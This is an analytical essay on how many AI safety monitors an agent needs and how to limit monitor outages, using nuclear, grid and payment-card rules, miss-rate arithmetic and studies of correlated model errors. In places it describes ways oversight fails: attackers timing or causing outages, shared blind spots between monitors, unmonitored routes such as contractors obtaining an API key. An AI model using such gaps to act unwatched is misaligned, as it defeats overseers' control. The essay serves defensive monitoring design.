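None of these regimes counts the substitute as the missing equipment. A sprinkler system with a fire watch is still impaired, and the tags stay on the valve until someone restores the system. AI monitoring is more complicated because a person can be a monitor. If a reviewer approves every command before it runs, the company could argue that the reviewer is a second blocking monitor and that it never fell below two. The argument is sound if the reviewer can do the job, but then the reviewer has to pass the same tests as A would. If the company offers the reviewer only as a compensating measure, it is admitting that it is one monitor short.

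### Substitutes for an AI monitor

*Suspension* is the most reliable substitute, since an agent that isn't running can't do anything dangerous. It also costs much less for software than for an oil well. Still, the company should make things safe first, as drillers do. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in both and some in neither. For a planned upgrade, the engineer can let the agent finish or reverse the step it is on. If both monitors fail, or the agent is already misbehaving, stopping it at once is usually better than letting it do either.

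*Reduced permissions* let useful work continue. Between ten and two, the company could let the agent read files and edit code inside its project, but block anything that changes a live system until A returns. This is the equivalent of flying only by day. Software that the agent can't change has to enforce the restriction, because an instruction in the prompt relies on the agent to obey it. A "read-only" mode is safe only if it also limits where the agent can send data, because an agent that can read confidential files and visit websites could leak the files without changing anything.

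*Lower volume* is a weaker substitute. If the agent issues half as many commands, it will probably take about half as many dangerous actions, assuming these are spread evenly through its work. But one command can delete a database, and slowing the agent down doesn't make that command less harmful. Lower volume is mainly useful for making another substitute practical, especially human review.

*Human review* is the substitute most companies would try first, and it is easy to overrate. Suppose the agent issues 240 commands an hour and a careful reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. One reviewer can check 120 an hour, so the company has to halve the agent's speed, add a second reviewer, or send only the riskier commands for approval. If it does none of these, the reviewer will probably start approving commands without reading them.

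Human reviewers can miss dangerous commands through inattention even when they have enough time. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, while the classifier blocked most of them. A company that replaced a classifier like that with someone like those testers would have very little protection, even though its outage log would name a substitute. A trained reviewer with a short list of forbidden actions and no stake in finishing the agent's task should do better. The company could test this by adding harmless commands that look dangerous to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

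### When human review is too slow

If the agent has to wait for approval, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't let unapproved actions through. Slow review becomes a safety problem when the agent acts first and a person reviews the action afterwards.

Process engineers use what IEC 61511 calls the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the harm that follows if the safety system does nothing. A tank that takes 20 minutes to overheat gives an operator time to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and close a valve. If the tank would burst in 10 seconds, the plant needs an automatic system. A fire watch can help for the same reason, since many fires start small and a patrol may find one before it spreads.

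For an agent, the company likewise adds up the time it takes to detect the action, alert someone, decide and intervene, and compares the total with the time before the harm becomes permanent. OpenAI's targets for its most serious alerts allow up to about an hour from concerning activity to a pause. That could be fast enough to cancel a bank transfer scheduled for the next morning, but it is much too slow for an email containing customers' medical records, which nobody can reliably take back once it is sent. Whether it is fast enough for a deleted database depends on whether the company has a recent backup that the agent couldn't also delete.

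Short gaps in monitoring need the same care. An offshore platform may bypass a low-pressure sensor for 45 seconds without assigning anyone to watch. In that time, the agent above could issue three commands, and a company's 1,000 such agents could issue 3,000. The offshore threshold is safe because engineers know how a pump behaves in its first 45 seconds, but nobody can predict an agent's next three commands with that confidence.

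Monitor B is still running during the four-hour upgrade and will stop most dangerous commands, but the company needed A to stop the ones B misses. If the rule requires two monitors that can stop a command before it runs, a person who reads the log an hour later can't stand in for A, however carefully they read it. The company would have to make the agent wait for the reviewer's approval, take away the permissions that make an irreversible command possible, or stop the agent until two o'clock.

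## Calculating what an outage costs

Existing time limits range from zero for a blowout preventer to 120 days for some aircraft equipment, and nobody set them with AI agents in mind. A drafter who wants to set a limit for AI monitors rather than borrow one has to estimate how many more dangerous actions get through while a monitor is off. The AI figures in the examples below are illustrations, not measurements.

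### Two monitors, one of them off

In the four-hour case, B keeps running while A is off. Let m be B's miss rate and c the chance that A misses a dangerous action that B has missed. With both monitors on, a dangerous action gets through only if both miss it, so the combined miss rate is m·c. With A off, the miss rate is m.

If A is off for a share f of the agent's traffic, and dangerous actions occur evenly throughout that traffic, the average miss rate is:

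(1 − f)·m·c + f·m

The first term covers the traffic that both monitors watch, and the second covers the traffic that only B watches.

Suppose m = 0.1, c = 0.1 and f = 0.05, and the agent attempts 10,000 dangerous actions over a long period. It attempts 9,500 with both monitors on, and 1% of those, or 95, get through. It attempts the other 500 with A off, and 10% of those, or 50, get through. The 5% of attempts made with A off account for about a third of the 145 misses, and the outage raises the average miss rate from 1% to 1.45%.

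Now suppose A catches fewer of the actions that B misses, with c = 0.6. The outage raises the average only from 6% to 6.2%, because A added little to begin with. The same 50 actions get through while A is off, but A would have caught only 20 of them, compared with 45 in the first example.

The second company lets through more dangerous actions than the first, even though outages increase its misses by only about 3%, against 45% for the first. It misses 6% of dangerous actions with both monitors on, while the first misses 1.45% with outages included. A rule that allowed longer outages wherever the increase was small would reward companies whose two monitors are near-copies of each other. The drafter therefore needs to limit the miss rate with both monitors on, as well as how much outages may add to it.

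The effect of an outage also depends on which monitor is off. If B goes down, the miss rate becomes A's own, which could be much higher than B's. Suppose that in the second example A misses 30% of all dangerous actions on its own. An outage of A raises the miss rate from 6% to 10%, but an outage of B raises it to 30%, so the two monitors may need different limits.

An operator should calculate f from traffic, not hours. If a tenth of the month's commands fall in the four-hour outage, the average miss rate with m and c both at 0.1 is 1.9%, while calculating from hours would give 1.05%.

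The formula also gives the effect of the loophole in the eight-hour rule. A company that switches A off for eight hours every working day runs without it for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Even if the agent's traffic is constant day and night, the average miss rate rises from 1% to about 3.1%.

### When dangerous actions cluster in an outage

These averages hold only if dangerous attempts are as common during an outage as at any other time. If they are five times as common during an outage, the 5% of traffic that arrives while A is off contains 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.95), or about 21%, of the dangerous attempts. The average miss rate is then about 0.79 × 1% + 0.21 × 10%, or 2.9%, twice the earlier figure.

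| Frequency of dangerous attempts during the outage, compared with other times | Share of all attempts that fall in the outage | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1% | 1.1% |
| The same | 5% | 1.45% |
| 5 times | 21% | 2.9% |
| 50 times | 72% | 7.5% |

The 2.9% can also understate the damage if the outage attracts extra attempts. If a period that would have had 1,000 attempts has 1,200 because of the outage, about 34 get through, compared with 10 of the original 1,000 if A had stayed on.

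Clustering is most likely when the reason for switching the monitor off is also a source of danger. In AISI's hacking exercises, for example, the classifiers did not run on traffic that was far more likely than usual to contain an attack. Those runs were a tiny share of the models' activity that month, so they would hardly have changed an average over all of a developer's traffic. An operator should therefore calculate the miss rate separately for tests, each product and each group of exempt users.

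A publicly announced outage can also concentrate attacks, because someone who wants to hijack the agent can wait for it. This is a small problem for rules that rely on declared outages, because only the staff who supervise the agent, and perhaps a regulator, need to know in advance. The operator can tell everyone else afterwards. It is worse if an attacker causes the outage, for instance by flooding A with requests until it crashes. Every attack that follows then falls inside the outage, so B's 10% miss rate applies to all of them, whatever the yearly average.

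Some tests and maintenance can set off the disturbances that safety equipment exists to handle, as the NRC notes in Regulatory Guide 1.177, which explains how a nuclear plant can justify a longer repair period. In software, an engineer upgrading A may also be changing the agent's permissions or moving its data, and an agent whose usual route is blocked may try a dangerous one.

An operator can keep the figure in the table's first row low, so that the outage adds almost no risk, by scheduling an upgrade for a quiet hour and holding back the agent's riskier jobs. But the operator must base a low figure on evidence of what the agent was doing at the time. An agent that works through its queue overnight may be busy when the company's staff are not.

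### Equipment that fails without anyone noticing

So far, m and c describe monitors that are running but make mistakes. Engineers who work with pumps and valves mostly worry that the equipment may already be broken when someone needs it. An emergency pump is idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test or emergency. An AI monitor can also fail silently, as Anthropic's classifiers did on its contractor platforms.

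Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which an idle device fails, and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is broken is close to zero. A time t later, it is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs steadily to λT just before the next test, so its average over the whole interval is half of that:

λT/2

This average is the device's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work if an emergency comes at a random moment.

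If either of two devices can do the job, they fail independently, and workers test both at the same time, the chance that both are broken at time t is (λt)². Averaging that from 0 to T gives (λT)²/3. Squaring the average for one device would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both devices' chances of being broken are highest at the same time, late in the interval.

Two devices rarely fail independently, since a flood or a batch of bad lubricant can disable both. Let β (beta), the common-cause share, be the proportion of a device's failures that come from a cause that disables its partner as well. These shared failures occur at the rate βλ and also stay hidden for half an interval on average, so they add βλT/2. NRC's guide models them in the same way for two redundant components, by multiplying β by one component's chance of being out through random failure. The chance that neither device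 works is roughly:

(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Suppose each device fails about once in 50 months and workers test it every month, so λT = 0.02. Suppose also that a tenth of each device's failures have a shared cause, so β = 0.1. One device alone would be broken 1% of the time. If failures were always independent, two devices would both be broken about 0.013% of the time, or 1 in 7,500. Shared causes add 0.1 percentage points, which brings the total to about 0.113%, or 1 in 880. They therefore account for 88% of the time that neither device works.

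A third device hardly helps if the same cause would disable it too, because the 0.1% from shared failures remains. Workers could reduce that figure by testing each device once a month, two weeks apart, and checking the other device whenever one fails its test. A shared failure would then stay hidden for at most half a month, which halves its contribution to 0.05% without adding routine tests. The devices would also be less likely to be down at the same time for unrelated reasons, so the total falls to about 0.058%. The NRC expects staggered tests to reduce the risk from failures that develop between tests.

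The common-cause share, β, limits a pair of pumps much as c limits a pair of AI monitors. In the example, when the first device is broken, the second is also broken about 11% of the time, and making both devices more reliable can't bring that figure below β. For AI monitors, the shared cause may be a crash or a blind spot, such as a type of attack that neither monitor's training covered. Testing can reveal a broken pump, but a shared blind spot won't show up in a test that only checks whether the monitors respond.

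### A breakdown is riskier than an upgrade

Under the same model, an operator should worry more about the remaining device after a breakdown than during planned maintenance. If workers take one healthy pump apart, the chance that the other is broken is its ordinary 1%. If one pump has just failed, there is a 10% chance that a shared cause disabled both. Adding the ordinary 1% gives about 11%.

The NRC tells plants to distinguish between failed components and those taken down for maintenance when they calculate risk. The common-cause term becomes β if a component has failed, and the remaining component's ordinary unavailability if workers have taken one down for maintenance. In the maintenance case, the plant may set the term to zero if workers first test the remaining component successfully and the job is short compared with the interval between tests.

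So a quick test of B before the engineer switches A off removes most of the risk that B has already failed, and takes almost no effort. The test doesn't change m, because a working B still makes mistakes. If A goes down by itself, perhaps because of a faulty configuration file that the company also sent to B, the company should test B immediately. This arithmetic doesn't support the grid rules' greater leniency towards unplanned outages, because the risk per hour is at least as high as in a planned outage.

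### From added risk to a time limit

Regulatory Guide 1.177 turns an outage into a single number. The accident that it measures is core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The plant's engineers estimate how often core damage would occur with the equipment out of service, subtract how often it would occur normally, and multiply by the length of the outage:

added risk = (R₁ − R₀) × d

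Here R₁ is the accident rate with the equipment out, R₀ is the normal rate, and d is the longest outage that the rule would allow. The normal rate already includes the ordinary downtime of the plant's other equipment. If L is the largest added risk that the regulator will accept, then the longest acceptable outage is:

d = L ÷ (R₁ − R₀)

In the guide's 2011 edition, NRC considers the added risk from a single outage small if it is below one in a million (1.0 × 10⁻⁶). It applies a second limit, ten times stricter, to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a second revision of the guide, which NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* still listed as the latest in February 2026. A drafter quoting the threshold should take it from that revision and check it again later, because NRC has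 proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations.

Suppose a reactor's normal rate is 2 core-damage accidents in 100,000 years, and taking one emergency pump out of service raises it to 12 in 100,000. The increase is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 per year. Dividing one in a million by that gives a hundredth of a year, or about 88 hours. The NRC prefers standard periods such as 24 hours, 72 hours or 7 days because they simplify scheduling and auditing, so the plant would probably ask for 72 hours.

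For a one-time extension, NRC accepts ten times the added risk, or one in 100,000, if the plant takes effective compensating measures. In the example, that would allow about 36 days. This is a useful model for an AI rule because it sets a fixed limit on the added risk from a longer outage and requires the operator to compensate for it. NRC also warns plants against relying too heavily on such measures and gives no credit for those already in place.

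The one-in-a-million test applies to each outage, and NRC acknowledges that plants' operating rules usually don't limit how often outages occur. Ten 72-hour outages in one year would each pass the test in the example, but together they would add about 8 in a million, or roughly 40% of the reactor's normal yearly risk. For a permanent change, a plant must therefore also meet separate guidelines on the increase in its average yearly risk. That calculation must include maintenance as well as breakdowns, and NRC estimates that a component may be down for maintenance three to ten times as often as it fails.

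Averages can also hide overlapping outages. NRC points out that when several pieces of equipment get longer repair periods, their outages are more likely to coincide. This has little effect on the plant's average risk but can make the risk very high during the overlap. Similarly, if A and B are both off for the same 43 minutes in a 30-day month, the average miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, but every dangerous action gets through during those 43 minutes. NRC therefore requires restrictions on the most dangerous combinations of outages, regardless of the average risk.

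The NRC also will not accept a request that rests on the calculation alone. The plant must show that it keeps enough layers of protection, in view of principles such as the single-failure criterion. This is partly because a risk model leaves out unforeseen failures, which AI companies have more reason to expect than reactor owners do.

### The same calculation for an AI monitor

For the agent, let a be the number of dangerous actions it attempts per hour. With A off, the extra number that get through each hour is a·m·(1 − c). If the rule tolerates an added risk of L per outage, the time limit is:

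d = L ÷ (a·m·(1 − c))

Suppose the agent attempts one dangerous action per 1,000 hours, m and c are both 0.1, and the drafter will accept one extra missed action per 1,000 outages. The limit is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 11 hours. The answer is very sensitive to the circumstances, as these variations show:

| Circumstances | Time limit |
|---|---|
| One agent, m = 0.1, c = 0.1 | 11 hours |
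| Dangerous attempts are five times as frequent during the outage | 2.2 hours |
| A watches 100 such agents, and goes down for all of them | 7 minutes |
| A adds little to B (c = 0.6) | 25 hours |

The last row shows the perverse result from earlier, in which the company with the weaker pair of monitors is allowed the longer outage. A drafter can remove it by setting c to zero in this formula, as if A caught everything that B missed. Both companies are then allowed 10 hours. This assumption is cautious, but it shortens the limit only slightly when the monitors complement each other, from 11 hours to 10. It also lets the drafter set a time limit without knowing c, though the company would still have to measure c to show that it had two useful monitors to begin with.

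The 100-agent row matters most in practice, and it is the best reason to limit an outage by commands as well as by hours.

### The missing inputs

Nuclear plant operators can estimate the formula's inputs from decades of records of failures, repairs and tests, but for AI systems most of those inputs are missing or unreliable.

*The rate of dangerous attempts, a,* is the biggest unknown. AISI's figures for Mythos 5 come from hard hacking exercises, so they are a poor guide to the rate for a coding agent in an ordinary company. A company's own clean record also leaves the rate uncertain. If an agent has run for 1,000 hours without a dangerous attempt, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours (the usual 95% upper bound after seeing none). At that rate, the 11-hour limit falls to under 4 hours. NRC prefers a plant to use its own data, but cautions that limited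 experience can produce "very optimistic values". A company's record also omits any attempt that both monitors missed, unless someone found it another way.

*The miss rate, m,* has been measured for some monitors, but often in small tests. Anthropic's figure of 17% comes from 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range alone changes the time limit by a factor of three. An attacker who studies the monitor may also evade it much more often than the actions in the test set did.

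*The overlap, c,* is harder to measure, because the only useful cases are the ones B has already missed. A test on those 52 actions would leave about nine such cases. If B misses 10% of dangerous actions, the company needs around 1,000 test cases to get 100 to test A on. It could use A's overall miss rate instead only if the two monitors' errors were unrelated, and AI models often make the same mistakes.

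The harm from a missed action varies widely. Reactor engineers can add up risks because they have agreed to count one outcome, core damage. A missed command might delete a temporary file or a hospital's records, and a formula that counts each as one miss doesn't measure the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A drafter could narrow "dangerous action" to actions that cause serious and irreversible harm, but these are rarer, so their rates would be even harder to estimate.

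The acceptable risk, L, has no agreed value for AI agents. The NRC's figure of one in a million is a judgement about reactor accidents, and there is no reason it should suit an agent that handles refunds or one that can control a power station. The drafter has to either state a figure or set a time limit that implies one.

NRC finds that the calculated risk of a longer repair period is fairly insensitive to uncertainty, because most errors affect the estimates with and without the equipment in similar ways. An AI drafter can benefit from this by calculating the proportional increase in misses instead of the absolute number. The terms a and m then cancel out, leaving an increase of f·(1 − c)/c.

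The 72 hours a year that Lawrence Livermore supported for nuclear instrument power can serve as a trial figure. For an agent that runs all year with steady traffic, f is about 0.8%. With c = 0.1, the outages would increase misses by about 7%, or by about 36% if dangerous attempts were five times as frequent while A was off. A company can't eliminate the uncertainty about how frequent those attempts would be, so it has to reduce it by controlling what the agent does during the outage.

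## Whether software monitors can be counted like physical ones

Most of the rules described so far are regulators' rules for pumps, detectors and control rooms. An AI company could object that its monitors are programs and need their own counting rule, because copies of a program share every mistake, one setting can switch off several monitors for some users and not others, and a spare copy takes only minutes to start. Unlike a pump, a monitor that reads transcripts can also go back and check what it missed.

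### Copies of a program fail together

Two pumps of the same model usually wear out at different times, so one can take over when the other breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the success of duplicate hardware to this independence, and notes that the same conclusion doesn't immediately follow for software. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. If a dangerous command gets past monitor A, it will almost certainly get past a second copy of A, so c, the chance that one monitor misses what the other has missed, is close to 1.

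Engineers have tried to solve this with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. With two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe response. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned the signals red if their two programs disagreed. These arrangements protect against a mistake in one program, but not against one that both share.

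*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of every program.

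Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random cases. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been tested on several million cases in an earlier experiment. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once in two of those cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

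Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program that failed on fewer than one case in 1,000 overall failed on all 323 of them. The programmers had not copied each other, but they made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

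A second program was still well worth having. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a typical pair failed together on about 13. The second program therefore worked correctly in about 98% of the cases where the first one failed. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together much less often, so a company that assumed independence would have overestimated its safety.

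Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already acknowledged significant limits in the original paper. The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program, or that multiple versions are useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked probably wouldn't do much to reduce the shared faults.

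Assuming that monitors fail independently saves a lot of testing. Suppose a company tests each of two monitors on 300 dangerous actions and neither misses any. The company can be fairly confident that each monitor misses fewer than 1%. If it assumes independence, it can multiply the two figures and claim that both monitors miss the same action fewer than 1 in 10,000 times. Without the assumption, it would need to test the pair on about 30,000 dangerous actions without both monitors missing the same one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify the assumption at the level of reliability aircraft need.

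### Language models share mistakes

Many AI monitors are language models, the same kind of system that runs chatbots and agents. Language models are trained rather than written line by line, so the students' geometry mistakes don't carry over directly. But AI companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, and two groups of researchers have measured how much the models' errors overlap.

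*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. For every pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

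Buying the second monitor from another company helps only somewhat, so an auditor can't judge independence from the suppliers' names. After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and about 2 on the smaller one. Pairs of more accurate models also had more errors in common. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

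These percentages aren't values of c, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while c is the chance that the second is wrong at all. A monitor that answers only "safe" or "dangerous" can miss a dangerous command only by answering "safe", so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The study is evidence that models share causes of error, but it can't provide the value of c that a drafter needs.

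Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. It starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score is 0 when the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 when they always agree. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.) Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they were independent, both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 90%. They disagree on the other 10%, and because their miss rates are equal, each misses 5% that the other catches. Each misses 10% in total, so both must miss the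 same remaining 5%. The similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, and c, the chance that one monitor misses an action the other has missed, is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The pair lets through five times as many dangerous actions as independent monitors would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model (41% against 51%). A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may likewise accept the agent's mistakes.

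Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and recognising a dangerous command is a different task. They also predate the models that companies now use as monitors. If errors kept converging as accuracy rose, newer monitors would share more errors, but a reliable estimate of c for a particular pair would require testing that pair.

### Physical equipment also fails together

Physical safeguards often fail together, but the company's objection assumes that they fail separately. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights* (2003) reviews cases in which a shared cause disabled a plant's emergency generators. Most of the complete failures since 1985 began in the instruments and controls, although a different part was at fault each time.

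Nuclear engineers look for these causes when they model a plant's risk. They group components that could fail together, typically because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, according to an NRC report. For AI monitors, an equivalent list would include the underlying model, the training data, the instructions in the prompt and the cloud service.

Nuclear plant operators also check the remaining equipment after a breakdown. One plant's operating rules, published by the NRC, give the operator 24 hours after losing a diesel generator to either establish that the same cause hasn't disabled the other one or test it. According to an industry history in the NRC's files, the agency's standard specifications have since the mid-1970s required operators to start the remaining generator. An AI company that finds monitor A missing a new kind of attack should immediately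 test monitor B on the same attack, even if B seems to be running normally.

Digital controls made the nuclear problem more like the AI one. A plant may have two sets of safety equipment, called trains, each with its own pumps and power. If identical software controls both, one programming error can disable both. NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2012), a guide for the agency's reviewers, warned that software errors "could defeat the redundancy achieved by hardware architecture".

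Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed the agency's current approach in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Dorman explained that shared failures had worried regulators since the mid-1960s and that older analog controls were less of a risk because they had no software. Under the policy in force since 1993, a plant needed a second, different way to protect itself against any shared digital failure that could disable a safety function. Dorman wanted to let plants show that other measures were good enough.

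The Commission approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sets out the four points of the new policy, which work as follows:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough different layers of protection, in a depth that matches the risk.
2. It analyses each shared failure that could plausibly occur.
3. It shows that the failure can be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If it can't, it must provide a diverse means of protection, which is one that the same failure is unlikely to disable.
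4. The control room has separate displays and controls, so that staff can watch the plant and start critical safety functions by hand.

The diverse means can perform a different function, and it can be an ordinary system of good enough quality or a person who can act in time. For an AI agent, it might be a plain list of forbidden commands, which contains no language model and so can't share a language model's blind spots. The list would catch far fewer kinds of danger than A does, but it could cover the few commands that would do the worst damage.

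Dorman also decided against relying on estimates of how likely a digital failure is. The NRC lacked the experience to have confidence in such figures, so it would instead assess a deliberately pessimistic case. The AI equivalent is to assume that c is 1, meaning that A misses everything B misses, and then ask how much harm would follow. (For a time limit, the cautious assumption was the opposite one, that c is zero.)

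This policy governs how the NRC reviews a plant's design, not how the operator counts equipment on a given day. Two trains with identical software are still two operable trains if both work, and the plant relies on the design the NRC has already reviewed to protect against a shared software error. The updated guide for that review, NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), is also about faults hidden in the design. An AI rule could divide the work the same way. Before deployment, the company would show that A and B are different enough to qualify as two monitors. After that, an auditor would only need to check whether each was operable.

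### A monitor can be on for only some of the traffic

A pump that stops is off for the whole plant, but a software monitor is often on for some requests and off for others, depending on who sent them or which setting came with them. For example, Anthropic's shared switch on its contractor platforms turned off classifiers there but left the same classifiers working elsewhere.

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands in a day, and A and B each check 98% of them. Both monitors have the same coverage in either of these companies, but the gaps fall differently:

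| | Both monitors check | Only one checks | Neither checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting turns off both monitors for the same 200 commands | 9,800 | 0 | 200 |
| Separate settings turn off each monitor for a different 200 | 9,600 | 400 | 0 |

The first company had two monitors on a larger share of its commands, 98% against 96%, but 200 of its commands had no monitor. If each monitor alone misses 10% of dangerous actions and a pair misses 1%, the first company lets through about 3% of all dangerous actions and the second about 1.4%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many commands had two monitors and how many had none, which can't be worked out from each monitor's own coverage.

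The criticality alarm rule already counts detectors for each area, and counting monitors for each command applies the same principle to a smaller unit. This is practical because software can record which monitors checked each command, while nobody could record which pump cooled each litre of water.

A company can only count the requests it knows about. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The Next Web reports that they used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biological weapons. A list of approved routes would have left this route out. The count is more reliable if the company starts from the model's own record of every request it answered, then looks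 for those that no monitor checked.

### Noticing a silent loss

Two existing sets of rules require operators to watch the software that does the watching.

Companies that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly* reproduces requirement 10.7.2, which applies to failures of intrusion detection, anti-malware software and several other controls. It also applies to failures of audit logging and log review tools, so a company must detect when its logging stops.

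Under the next requirement, according to Cloudaware's *10.7.3 Failures of any critical security controls systems are responded to promptly*, a company must respond to a failure by restoring the control, finding the cause and preventing a repeat. It must also record when the failure began and ended, and deal with any security problems that arose in between. Until 31 March 2025 the requirement applied only to service providers, as WithPCI explains, but it now applies to every company the standard covers.

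The start time is the most useful of these details for AI monitors, because a gap can go unnoticed for months. But a drafter should change the wording, because "promptly" gives an auditor no deadline to check, and a company could argue that a control hasn't failed if the software worked as configured. The phrase "stops performing its function, for any reason" would rule out that argument.

The electricity grid has a narrower rule. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have an "alarm process monitor", which alerts control room staff when the software that produces their alarms has failed. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators. According to a NERC filing, the drafters considered the official report on the August 2003 blackout, among other documents.

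NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" monitor, in which the alarm software sends a regular signal and a second program alerts staff if the signal stops. An earlier draft of the standard required the second program to be independent. NERC dropped that word and allowed the second program to run inside the same system, as long as it doesn't fail at the same moment as the alarm software. This is a sensible limit, since requiring every monitor to have its own monitor would create an endless chain.

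A heartbeat would have missed Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers were running normally on other traffic. Another part of the NERC standard, closer to the problem of partial loss, requires operators to have criteria for judging the quality of the data they receive and to show that quality to their staff. NERC's examples of suspect data include readings that haven't changed within a set time and values that someone has typed in to override a sensor. The AI equivalent would be an alert when the share of commands a monitor checks falls on any route, or when someone changes a setting that exempts traffic.

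### Spare copies

The cost of a third control centre was a good reason to excuse grid operators' outages, but an AI company can often copy a monitor and start it within minutes.

In the four-hour case, the engineer could have left the old version of A running while installing the new one on another server. After the new version passed its tests, the engineer could have sent the agent's commands to it and then shut down the old one. The agent would have had two working monitors throughout, so there would have been no outage to excuse.

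Running a copy of A alongside A adds almost no protection, because both miss the same actions. If the copy replaces A, protection stays the same, because B still runs alongside a monitor with A's strengths. A company that needs C only during upgrades therefore doesn't have to develop a new kind of monitor.

Different versions of a program are also getting cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that writing N versions used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models can write them. But if one model writes them all, they may well reflect the same misunderstandings, as the students' programs did.

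Running a second copy of A for four hours in a 720-hour month adds only about 0.6% to A's computing bill, so capacity is a harder problem than cost. A monitor that reads everything thousands of agents do may need hundreds of scarce chips, and the company would need twice as many during the changeover. It can reduce this need by upgrading in stages. If A runs on ten servers, the company can take down one at a time while the other nine each handle about 11% more work. Until the upgrade is finished, the old version checks some commands and the new version checks the rest, so the records should show which version checked each command.

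Another risk is that a new version of A may have an undiscovered fault, which a quick changeover would only put into service sooner. The company can run the new version beside the old one for a few days, without letting it block anything, and compare their answers. This isn't possible if the company is replacing the old version because attackers have learned how to get past it. The old version is then still running but can no longer do its job, and keeping it on just to maintain the count would be a mistake.

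Spare copies help least with breakdowns. If a faulty configuration file or a particular input crashed A, a fresh copy that loads the same file or receives the same input will crash too. A copy in the same data centre goes down in the same power cut, and nobody can start a copy if the service that launches programs has failed. Running the previous version on separate servers avoids some of these problems, but only if the company has kept that version working.

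There is good reason, then, for an AI rule to be stricter about planned upgrades than about breakdowns, as the grid rules are. It could excuse an upgrade only if the company shows why it couldn't keep the old version running, while still allowing a short repair period after a breakdown.

### Running a monitor after the fact

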